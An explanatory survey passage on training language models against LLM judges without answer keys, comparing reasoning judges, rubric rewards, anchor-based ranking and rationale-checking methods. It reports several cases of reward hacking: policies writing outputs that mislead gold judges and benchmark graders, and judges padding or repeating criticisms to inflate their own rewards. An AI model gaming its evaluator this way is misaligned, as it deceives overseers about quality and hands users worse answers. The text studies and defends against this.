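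## Training against a judge when there is no answer key

Most requests to a chat model have no answer key or good reference answer, so the judge has to work out on its own what makes one output better than another. Reward hacking is also harder to detect because there is nothing certain to compare the judge's grades with. Researchers therefore often treat a stronger judge's grades as the ground truth, as they did with GPT-4o in the runs with hybrid rewards. This works only if the policy cannot mislead the stronger judge too.

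### Judges that reason and judges that only grade

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b as this "gold" judge. It graded about 164,000 answers to general instructions on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its grades. Some judges gave a grade immediately, while others reasoned first. The reasoning judges were trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward that fell with the square of the error. For example, a judge that gave a 6 when the gold grade was 8 received a reward of 1 − 4/81, or about 0.95.

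The small judges then supplied the reward for training Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. Gpt-oss-120b graded the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out instructions but had no direct role in the training.

The policies learned to earn high grades from their own judges, and most came close to the top grade of 9. With judges that gave only a grade, the gold judge's grades eventually fell while the rewards kept rising. A larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak, but the gold judge's grades still fell even with the 14B judge, and also with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold judge's grades rose throughout.

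Static tests would not have predicted this. The agreement figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, on which 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement with gold judge | Result by the gold judge's grades |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, grade only | 87.8 | reward hacking |
| 14B, grade only, with criteria from the gold judge | 89.7 | reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | reward hacking |
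| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | high grades |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | high grades |

Policies trained against the 4B reasoning judge earned high gold grades, even though that judge had the lowest agreement in the table. Training against the judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking. Hacking was more severe against an 8B judge that wrote 43 tokens of reasoning on average than against one that wrote 200. The judge in the last row wrote 982.

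#### High grades for misleading outputs

The gold judge's grades rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. The researchers read more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that the policy consistently wrote text that misled the judge about its quality. Gpt-oss-120b gave these outputs high grades, even after the researchers added rules against this behaviour to its prompt.

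The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, the judge in Arena-Hard-V2, a later version of Arena-Hard. The 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, compared with 89.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared outputs in pairs, also relied on misleading outputs. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where OpenAI's o3 scored 86.8%. The policies built on the two Qwen models scored lower.

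The reasoning judges probably picked up some of the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so text that misled them also misled the gold judge. This would explain why judges that had learned to reason without imitation did not have the same effect. But nobody had trained the small judges to imitate GPT-4.1, so some of the weaknesses must be more general. Both large judges come from OpenAI, and a judge from another developer might have been harder to mislead.

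The high gold grades are therefore poor evidence that reasoning judges produce better policies. Some of the slow early rise may have been real improvement, but only language models did the grading.

### Why a good benchmark score may not carry over

A benchmark's fixed outputs may be very different from what a policy writes after 1,000 steps of training. The agreement figures above come from 738 outputs in the same collection as the judges' training data, so they could not show how the judges would evaluate the policies' later outputs.

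Many benchmarks test whether a judge can pick the better of two outputs, while GRPO needs a score for every output in a group. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar reward model and a generative judge on the same 40,500 labelled comparisons. The judge was clearly better at choosing between two outputs. But when the reward was the judge's probability of preferring an output to a baseline answer, the trained policy scored only 31.4% on AlpacaEval, compared with 30.5% for the policy trained with the scalar model. The researchers attribute this small gain to the judge being almost certain of its verdict once it has written out its reasons. The probability is then close to 0 or 1 and carries little information about how much better one output is.

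Three proposed remedies change how a judge arrives at its numbers.

### DeepSeek-GRM: principles, critiques and votes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built DeepSeek-GRM from Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google. It judges a set of outputs as follows:

1. It reads the request and the outputs, and writes principles, meaning the qualities that matter for this request.
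2. It writes a critique of the outputs based on those principles.
3. It gives each output a grade from 1 to 10.
4. It repeats the whole process up to 32 times, with the outputs in a different order, and a program adds up each output's grades.

Adding the grades produces a finer scale. Two outputs that tie at 8 in one round might total 250 and 241 after 32 rounds. Each round also starts with new principles, so a quality missed in one round may count in another. A separate scalar model, the meta reward model, predicts which rounds produced a correct verdict, and in the best setting only the half rated most likely to be correct count toward the total.

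Writing principles helps a judge only if the principles are good. On the difficult chat section of RewardBench, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles and 75.9% with principles it wrote itself. With only those principles that had led to correct verdicts, it scored 77.8%. The researchers therefore trained DeepSeek-GRM to write useful principles. They first trained it to imitate judgements that had given the right output the highest grade, then used GRPO with a reward of 1 for picking the best output and −1 for failing to.

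Across four sets of benchmark results, the judge averaged 67.9 with one round, 71.0 with 32 rounds, and 72.8 with the meta reward model added to those 32 rounds. GPT-4o averaged 71.3. On tasks with checkable answers, however, a scalar model built from the same Gemma model scored 66.7, while the best version of DeepSeek-GRM scored 63.2.

All of these results come from static tests. The researchers left the use of DeepSeek-GRM in reinforcement learning to future work, so the results do not show whether its grades stay reliable when a policy is trained to raise them. The meta reward model might even add a second set of errors for the policy to exploit.

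### CE-RM: the same criteria for every output

A judge that writes new criteria for each output may reward one for being brief and another for being thorough, which makes the two grades hard to compare. The judge in *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) instead writes its criteria from the request alone. It then grades each output separately under those same criteria, from 0 to 10 in half-point steps.

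In a preliminary test with Qwen3-Max, using the same criteria for all outputs to a request was more accurate than writing new criteria for each output, by 0.3 points on RewardBench, 1.0 on RewardBench 2 and 1.5 on RM-Bench. The benefit grew with the number of outputs per request, which is two, four and six respectively in these benchmarks and usually higher in a GRPO group.

The researchers trained their judge, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, on 5,700 pairs of outputs in which one was known to be better. The judge wrote four sets of criteria for each request and graded both outputs twice under each set. If the better output receives 8 and 7 under one set, and the worse one receives 7.5 and 6, the better output wins three of the four possible comparisons, so the set earns a reward of 0.75. Sets under which the better output wins fewer comparisons earn less, and the judge learns to avoid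 such criteria.

Hu and colleagues also tested the judge in training. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 250 steps, using groups of eight outputs, and measured the results on two versions of Arena-Hard:

| Source of the reward | Version 1 | Version 2, hard prompts | Version 2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 66.5 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| CompassJudger1-32B | 74.7 | 13.6 | 39.4 |
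| Similar 4B judge, new criteria for each output | 72.1 | 13.5 | 39.9 |
| CE-RM-4B | 77.6 | 18.2 | 49.1 |

The last two rows give the most useful comparison, because those judges had similar training and differed mainly in how they used criteria. In runs with groups of four, averaging four grades for each output raised the creative writing result further, from 42.9 to 48.0.

A language model graded all of these tests, including the creative writing test on which the Llama policy scored 89.6% with misleading outputs. The CE-RM runs were also much shorter than 700 steps, the point after which that policy's grades rose sharply. They show that shared criteria made a judge more useful early in training, but they give little evidence about longer runs.

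### RRC: counting wins against anchor outputs

RRC, which stands for ranking-based reward construction, does not ask the judge for a grade at all. The judge only compares outputs in pairs, and a program turns its choices into rewards. In one version, an output's reward is the number of other outputs in its group that it beats. In the other, a fixed copy of the model writes several anchor outputs to the same prompt in advance, and the reward is the number of anchors that the new output beats:

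$$r(x, o_i) = \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,o_i \succ a_k\,]$$

Here $o_i$ is the output, $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the anchors, and the term in the sum is 1 if the judge prefers the output to the anchor and 0 otherwise. The constant $\alpha$ scales the reward, which makes no difference under GRPO.

Suppose the policy writes four outputs, and the judge compares each one with four anchors:

| Output | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 | Anchor 3 | Anchor 4 | Reward | Advantage |
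|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | win | win | win | win | 4 | +1.63 |
| B | win | win | loss | loss | 2 | 0 |
| C | win | loss | loss | loss | 1 | −0.82 |
| D | loss | win | loss | loss | 1 | −0.82 |

The mean reward is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.22, which gives the advantages in the last column. The gap in advantage between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C, because more anchors lie between A and B.

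If the judge mistakenly prefers C to anchor 2, C's reward rises to 2. Its advantage rises from −0.82 to −0.23, while B's falls from 0 to −0.23 and D's falls to −1.15. Wang and colleagues can reduce such errors by repeating each comparison eight times and taking the majority verdict.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B with judges and scalar models of the same size. Two of their tests, MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) and MATH-500 (mathematics), have answer keys, so a policy cannot do well on them just by writing answers that a judge would rate highly.

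| Reward | AlpacaEval | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Judge's probability | 35.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes each | 41.3 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

The policies trained on the scalar model's scores or the judge's probability improved at chat but lost some general knowledge. The policies trained on anchor comparisons lost none and gained the most in mathematics, which is better evidence of real improvement than chat scores alone.

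Using anchors reduces the number of comparisons only when the group of outputs is large. With eight anchors, scoring 64 outputs takes 512 comparisons, while comparing the outputs with one another takes 2,016. For eight outputs, anchors take 64 comparisons instead of 28. Fixed anchors can also become too easy to beat, so that every output gets the same reward.

*RankBuffer* (2026) addresses both problems by keeping an ordered list of anchors for each prompt and adding some of the policy's own outputs to it during training. The judge places each new output in the list and compares outputs directly only when they land in the same gap. The method nearly matched the benchmark scores of RRC's version without anchors while using less than half as many judge tokens. Updating the list raised the average score from 55.0 to 57.3 when the first anchors came from an existing dataset, but lowered it from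 56.5 to 55.3 when they came from the policy.

### Rubrics

A rubric breaks the judge's task into smaller questions. It lists criteria for one particular prompt, each with a weight $w_k$, and the judge decides whether the output meets each one ($g_k = 1$) or not ($g_k = 0$). If all the weights are positive, the reward is the share of the total weight that the output earns:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

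With weights of 5, 3 and 2, an output that meets the first and last criteria earns 0.7.

Training against a judge can fail because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric rewards the wrong thing. Suppose a criterion requires an answer to name two side effects of a drug. A judge that accepts an answer with only one has misapplied it. But if no criterion penalises false statements, even a judge that applies the rubric correctly will give full marks to an answer that names both side effects and then recommends a dangerous dose.

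#### When the judge misapplies a criterion

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures the two problems separately. The Scale AI researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same outputs with the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect training. Before training, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed with it on 92% of the criteria in each domain.

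Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited GPT-4o mini in much the same way.

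The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, although GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of more than 53,000 cases, the judge credited an output that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it credited something the output only implied or did not support, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic.

#### When the rubric asks for the wrong thing

To test the rubrics themselves, the researchers asked the panel to compare the untrained model and the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

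The make-up of the rubrics may explain this, since about 90% of their weight rewarded an output for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% depended on whether statements were true or on what the output left out. During training, the outputs grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not test it by training a policy on rebalanced rubrics. They also ran each setting only once.

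A better judge still reduced the decline in overall quality. In medicine, quality rated without a rubric fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o mini as the judge and by 0.95 points with gpt-oss-120b. But a score on another rubric can hide the remaining decline. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b kept improving on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by doctors, but criteria that carry about three quarters of HealthBench's weight also reward the presence of content.

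Two other methods change the rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in a rubric and corrects them before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the policy cannot adapt to one fixed list. This may make a rubric harder to exploit, but it does not add any criteria that the rubric lacks.

#### Letting code check what it can

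Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, reduce the judge's role in scoring answers to questions about images. If a criterion has a definite answer, such as a number or a time, a language model copies the relevant value from the output and fixed code compares it with the correct one. The language model is not given the correct value, so it cannot copy that instead. A judge scores only the criteria that code cannot check. It is not given the image, because with the image it might fill in an answer that the output never gave.

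The rubric also separates essential criteria from additional ones. An output earns nothing if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, so extra detail cannot make up for a wrong answer.

The researchers tested these precautions on ordinary outputs and on 1,000 bad ones made for the purpose. The last three columns give the percentage of false positives:

| Setup | Accuracy on ordinary outputs | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool the scorer |
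|---|---|---|---|---|
| All precautions | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Correct values visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No fixed code | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary outputs was almost the same in all three setups and highest without the fixed code, so it would have been a poor basis for choosing among them. Even with all the precautions, 18% of attempts to fool the scorer succeeded.

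In training, the method beat a reward based only on the final answer by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 benchmarks. But its advantages depend on criteria with known answers, and there may be few of those for judging essays or advice.

### What a rising score proves

When a policy's score from one judge rises, the policy has learned to write what that judge, with that prompt and rubric, grades more highly. Testing on new prompts or a well-known benchmark adds little evidence if the judge stays the same. In the *RankBuffer* experiments, Qwen3-30B-A3B both supplied the rewards and graded the benchmarks. The policy's AlpacaEval score rose from 31.1% to 82.8%, but these scores don't show how much of the rise a different judge or a human reader would confirm.

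Reward hacking can also produce text that looks normal. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained policies against untrained language model judges on grade-school mathematics and found the judges easy to exploit. The outputs that exploited them were ordinary wrong solutions.

As in the runs with answer keys, the minimum outside check is an independent second judge. *Rubric Dropout* tested the policy every 20 steps on prompts unlike those in training, and had both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade each output. A growing gap between their grades is a warning that the policy is exploiting the training judge. If both judges use the same rubric, the gap will not reveal what the rubric leaves out, so the second judge also has to compare the policy's outputs with the starting model's without using the rubric, as the Scale AI panel did.

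A signal that is cheaper to compute than the panel's scores can help decide when to stop training. The Scale AI researchers had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable the same answers became without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted. It closely tracked the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and was smallest within 100 steps of their peak. GPT-4o mini's scores kept rising, so they did not indicate when to stop. However, the difference measures only how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it does not protect against a bad rubric.

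Before training, developers can also screen a judge for the flaws a policy is likely to find, which is the aim of *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026).

A second judge can share the first one's weaknesses, as GPT-4.1 did with gpt-oss-120b, so some of the evidence has to come from sources other than language models. Tests with answer keys, like the two in the RRC experiments, can reveal lost knowledge or skill. To assess the quality of open-ended writing, people have to regularly read samples from the trained policy and its starting model without knowing which model wrote which.

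## Whether the judge's written reasons can be trusted

Developers often call generative judges interpretable because they explain their verdicts, but that word can mean three things. A rationale is readable if a person can follow it. It is sound if its statements about the outputs are true and give a good reason for the verdict. It is faithful if the stated reasons are what led the judge to the verdict. If a judge picks an answer because it is longer, but justifies the choice by correctly pointing out a serious factual error in the other answer, its rationale is readable and sound but not faithful.

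Readability hardly needs an experiment. Most studies test soundness, usually by comparing the judge's reasons with a person's, and very few test faithfulness.

### A right verdict for the wrong reason

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user wants advertisements for a game called Tips, based on the idea of playing in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. Response A offers four advertisements with hashtags and never mentions the game's name. Response B offers three that include the name, under a heading that describes them as under 100 characters, but leaves out the idea of playing in advance. The human expert preferred B, noting that A omits the name, uses hashtags and breaks the limit, and that B omits part of the request.

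Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, also chose B. O3-mini's reasons were that B's heading mentions the limit, B uses emoji and B labels its options. None of these matches the expert's points. O3's reasons included the excess length, the missing name and B's omission, which are three of the expert's four points.

The character counts support the expert: three of A's four advertisements have 119, 105 and 120 characters, including hashtags. O3-mini apparently relied on B's heading, which happened to be true. A policy trained against a judge like this could earn the same reward by putting that heading above advertisements of any length.

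### Measuring spurious correctness

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, call a right verdict with an unsound rationale spurious correctness. They measure it as a share of the judge's right verdicts:

$$\text{spurious correctness} = \frac{\text{right verdicts whose rationale fails a check}}{\text{all right verdicts}}$$

The check needs a reference rationale for each pair of responses, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote these. For HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compared responses and explained their preferences, it merged several people's reviews into one. For two benchmarks without written reasons, it was given the right verdict and wrote a justification. Gemini 3 Pro also did the checking, by picking out the deciding factors in the reference and looking for them in the judge's rationale. A vague remark that one response is more detailed does not pass.

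These are some of the results on HelpSteer3:

| Judge | Right verdicts | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5, thinking version | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5, chat version | 77.5% | 20.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| RRM-32B (trained judge) | 74.7% | 59.0% |

The judges' accuracy differs by less than five points, but their rates of spurious correctness differ tenfold. The rate is high for gpt-oss-120b, the "gold" judge that policies learned to mislead in the experiments with reasoning judges. Models that reason at length usually had lower rates than their ordinary versions, though DeepSeek-V3.2's rate was higher with reasoning (29.5% against 24.9%).

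Gemini 3 Pro's own low rate means little, because the check compared its rationales with references it wrote itself. A failed check also doesn't prove that a rationale is false, since a judge may give a good reason that the reference leaves out. People who repeated the check on 53 of Qwen3-14B's rationales mostly agreed with Gemini 3 Pro (F1 of 0.90, where 1 is perfect), but they used the same references.

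Wang and colleagues use a finer measure that gives partial credit. GPT-5 split the human explanations in HelpSteer3 into separate points, and each judge had to list five reasons. Another model, the MetaJudge, then matched each reason to at most one point, so a broad remark could not count several times. The score is the share of human points that the judge's reasons matched. In the example, o3 scores 0.75 and o3-mini scores 0.

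The best of 19 models averaged only about 0.4 out of 1.0. A perfect score is not a realistic target, because two careful readers would also list somewhat different points. O3-mini's average was almost 50% below o3's, although the two had similar accuracy. Using a different matching model barely changed the scores. Wang and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a model hiding its aims, and their results don't show that the models intended to deceive.

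### What happens to the policy

Lai and colleagues tested whether spurious correctness, meaning right verdicts with bad reasons, harms the policy being trained. They trained Qwen3-8B with PPO against two judges from the table, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which were almost equally accurate. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's benchmark results kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

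The two judges differ in more than their reasons, so Lai and colleagues also trained pairs of judges that differed only in the reward. One judge in each pair received a reward of 1 for every correct verdict. The other, trained with R-Align, received it only if its rationale also passed the check. A cheaper model, gpt-oss-120b, did the checking. The table shows results for policies trained against the 14-billion-parameter judges, separating the five benchmarks scored with answer keys or automatic tests from the three graded by a language model.

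| Judge that supplied the reward | Five checkable benchmarks | Three graded benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| (policy before training) | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| Trained with R-Align | 57.0 | 69.5 |

R-Align produced the best policy overall, scoring 2.3 points above verdict-only training across all eight benchmarks. This policy lost the least on the checkable tasks but did not improve on them. The gains came from tests graded by language models, and such tests are weaker evidence of real improvement.

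Lai and colleagues also compared judges' scores with the average results of the policies they trained. On HelpSteer3, the share of pairs on which a judge gave both the right verdict and a sound rationale had a correlation of 0.95 with policy quality, compared with 0.37 for accuracy alone. Much of this difference seems to depend on one judge, RRM-32B. For the six judges whose policy scores the paper lists in full, the correlations work out to about 0.90 and 0.81. Checking rationales therefore seems most useful for spotting an accurate judge that will do badly when used for training, though the evidence for this comes from a single judge.

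### Why training on verdicts alone invites bad reasons

Suppose a judge finds the real difference between two responses in half of all pairs and guesses in the rest. Its verdict would be right 75% of the time, and a third of its right verdicts would be lucky guesses. But a guess almost never succeeds on a mathematics problem with a numerical answer, so a right answer there is good evidence of sound reasoning.

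*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models hardly ever reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. On HelpSteer3, however, the critique was flawed in 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.2% of those from RM-R1-7B, a small trained judge. Lai and colleagues reported a rate less than half as high for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same dataset. These rates depend heavily on the references and the checker, so only comparisons within one study are safe.

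Guessing alone cannot explain RRM-32B's rate of 59%. A judge with the same accuracy that guessed whenever it didn't know the answer would have a rate of about 34%. The check may be too strict, or the judge may use a shortcut, such as length or formatting, that predicts people's choices better than chance.

GRPO does not discourage such a shortcut if the reward depends only on the verdict. A rationale that identifies the real error gets the same advantage as one that praises the layout when both end in the right verdict. Training therefore reinforces careful checking only to the extent that it makes right verdicts more frequent.

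Four studies assessed judges' written reasons before and after training that rewarded only the verdict, and again after training that also rewarded the reasons. Two are already described, and the others are *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), whose method is called STEP-GRM, and the RightDiff study by Chen and colleagues.

| Study | Measure | Before | Verdicts only | Reasons too |
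|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, R-Align 14B | spurious correctness (lower is better) | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, RightDiff | spurious correctness (lower is better) | 10.8% | 22.5% | 4.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, MetaJudge | human points matched (higher is better) | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, STEP-GRM | right verdicts on single criteria (higher is better) | 58.6% | 54.3% | 65.8% |

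The judges' reasons became worse in all four cases under verdict-only training. Accuracy rose by 0.6 to 2.2 points in the three studies that report it before and after training, so an ordinary test would have shown improvement. Lai and colleagues' smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, was an exception to the decline in reasons, going from 45.8% to 44.6% on HelpSteer3.

In the MetaJudge study, 17.8% of the judge's reasons before training praised one response without comparing it with the other. After training that rewarded only the verdict, this rose to 62.0%, and more of the reasons concerned only style. When the reward also covered the reasons, one-sided praise almost disappeared.

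The last column probably overstates the benefit, because the judges were tested on much the same kind of check they had trained on. On creative writing, where different people had written the reasons, the MetaJudge method raised the share of matched points only from 23.9% to 25.3%. Verdict-only training lowered it to 16.8%, so the method at least prevented that decline.

### Rewarding a match with human critiques

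The most direct remedy is to reward the judge for giving the reasons that people gave. In Wang and colleagues' method, a wrong verdict scores 0 and a right one scores 1, with a bonus if the judge's critique is close enough to the human critique.

An initial test used 49 hand-labelled examples to measure whether a language model could recognise a flawed critique. Without a human critique for reference, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 73% of them and GPT-5 mini on 49%. When the models instead compared the critique's main points with those of the human critique, they were right on 92% and 86%. Models are therefore much better at checking another model's reasons when they have a human reference.

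Few datasets include written critiques, so the researchers trained a scalar model to predict the bonus for examples without them. They kept retraining it because the judge's critiques changed during training and a fixed version became less accurate.

The paper reports that the bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 64.8%. However, the seven published scores average 63.4%, so the gain is probably 1.9 points, not 3.2. The researchers then used the judge to train a policy for 100 steps and compared its answers with those of a policy trained against the verdict-only judge. On average across four grading models, the first policy's answers won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%. Its answers were also shorter, so length does not explain the result.

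The judge learned to exploit this reward too. The first version measured recall, the share of human points that the judge mentioned, so the judge listed far too many criticisms. If the human critique has two points and the judge lists ten that include both, recall is perfect. The researchers switched to F1, which also accounts for the share of the judge's points that match the human's. In this example F1 is only 0.33, below the 0.5 needed for the bonus.

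With longer training, the judge learned to repeat the same criticism many times, and its bonus kept rising while its verdicts got worse. Wang and colleagues then instructed the model that compares the critiques to check for repetition first.

The MetaJudge reward blocks both tricks more directly, because each reason can match only one human point, and unmatched reasons near the top of the list lower the score. A policy trained against the resulting judge scored 69.1% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, compared with 62.0% for verdict-only training. On hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error.

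### Checking the evidence for a verdict

Comparing a rationale with a human's can miss false claims and penalize correct rationales that differ from the human's. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore assesses rationales without a reference explanation. Its method, DeCert, treats a rationale as a certificate that should justify its verdict and scores it on three properties.

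- **Soundness.** A program splits the rationale into claims. A model checks whether the cited evidence supports each claim and whether each conclusion follows from earlier claims. A conclusion scores no higher than the weakest claim it depends on.
- **Coverage.** Another model lists up to six important issues in the responses without seeing the rationale. The score reflects how many of them the rationale addresses with valid claims.
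- **Decision support.** The method asks whether the verdict would still hold if everything the rationale left open favoured the other response.

For programming and science questions, the method gives correctness a weight of 0.40, following instructions 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. Suppose the rationale chooses A but establishes only that A is clearer. In the worst case, B is better on everything else, so the balance is 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70, which becomes a score of 0.15 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the rationale instead establishes that A is more correct and follows the instructions better, the worst-case balance is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 and the score is 0.65.

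The final quality score is the geometric mean of the three, so covering many issues cannot make up for false claims in a rationale. Sun and colleagues used these scores to build pairs of judgements for DPO. In about 3,000 of the 8,000 pairs, both judgements had the correct verdict but their rationales differed in quality, so training based only on verdicts could not have distinguished them.

A Qwen3-8B judge trained with DeCert scored 76.2% on RM-Bench, compared with 73.5% after verdict-only training on the same data. On JudgeBench, a harder test that required the right verdict in both orders, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 52.0%. The share of reasons whose conclusion did not follow fell from 21.5% to 3.3%, but a quarter of the reasons still called a response more correct without giving evidence, down from 35.0%. Language models do all the checking in DeCert, so their errors also enter the training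 data. Sun and colleagues did not test a policy trained against the judge, so it is unknown whether a policy would learn to exploit those errors.

### Supervising the steps of the evaluation

STEP-GRM and RightDiff both divide the judgement into steps and reward the intermediate ones. In STEP-GRM, the judge writes several criteria, decides which response is better on each, and then gives an overall verdict. A separate 4-billion-parameter model, the probe, also decides which response is better on each criterion. It is given the request, the two responses and that criterion, but not the overall verdict. If the judge prefers response A on all four of its criteria, while the probe prefers A on two, B on one and calls one a tie, the judge gets half of the reward for this step because they agree on two of the four.

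This discourages a judge from choosing a winner and then awarding it every criterion. The judge was right on 56.5% of single criteria without the probe's reward and 65.8% with the full method. But the probe may share some of this bias, because it learned from a larger model's complete evaluations, and that model may already have slanted its decisions on single criteria towards its overall winner.

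The RightDiff judge turns the differences it marks as important, such as a factual error, into criteria and ignores the rest, such as a difference in length when the user did not ask about length. Its reward is zero for a wrong verdict and otherwise depends on how much of the reference evidence it found. The number of claims that count is capped at the number of items in the reference. Without this cap, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3, much like the judge rewarded for recall.

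Judges that gave better reasons improved the policy only slightly. In both studies, the judges selected training pairs for Qwen2.5-7B. With 8-billion-parameter judges, the policies scored 56.6% and 56.4% on Arena-Hard, while a policy trained with a scalar Skywork model scored 55.1%. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, the judge-trained policies led by one point or less.

### Whether the reasons produced the verdict

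A judge could pass all these checks and still have reached its verdict before writing anything. Dividing the evaluation into steps does not rule this out, because a finished RightDiff judge sees both responses from the start and writes the whole evaluation in one go. Sun and colleagues state that their tests do not establish faithfulness.

A direct test would keep the two responses fixed and change the rationale. Researchers could delete the decisive reason, or replace it with one that favours the other response, and see whether the verdict changes. Such experiments on generative judges are hard to find, and the closest ones change something other than the rationale.

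Sun and colleagues edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, then checked whether the judge's rationale changed with it. An untrained Llama judge updated its assessment in 64.5% of cases and a DeCert-trained one in 88.9%. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 87.2% and 93.4%. In 30.5% of cases, the untrained Qwen judge also repeated a claim that the edit had made false, so some of its rationales must have contained both the new assessment and the old claim. The experiment shows that the trained judges' reasons depend on the text of the responses, but not that their verdicts depend on those reasons, because the edit could affect each separately.

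*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) had judges evaluate summaries and changed the labels attached to the material, which are a cue from outside the text. The judges frequently produced rationalisations to fit the changed labels. A more structured prompt and a second technique reduced the problem. This is the closest evidence of unfaithful reasons, but it covers only summarisation and has no confidence intervals or repeated runs.

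In the RRC experiments, a judge was almost certain of its verdict once it had written its reasons. The verdict may have followed from the reasons, or an early preference may have shaped both. In the MetaJudge study, a judge rewarded only for its reasons began to give verdicts that contradicted them. Good reasons therefore don't guarantee a verdict that agrees with them, at least under unusual training.

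Research on language models' reasoning in general often tests whether a model admits that a hint in the prompt influenced its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may repeat a hint without using it, or mention it only to reject it. Identifying admissions is also error-prone. Human annotators agreed with only 36% of the admissions identified by gpt-oss-20b, compared with 80% of those identified by GPT-4o.

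### What a reader can learn from a rationale

A rationale is still useful without proof that it is faithful, because readers can easily check its claims against the output. In one of the disputed VerifyBench cases, the judge's working revealed a probable error in the human label, whereas a score alone would have shown only a disagreement. In the advertising example, o3-mini's reasons suggest that it accepts a response's own claim to have met a limit. A scalar score could favour B for the same bad reason without revealing it.

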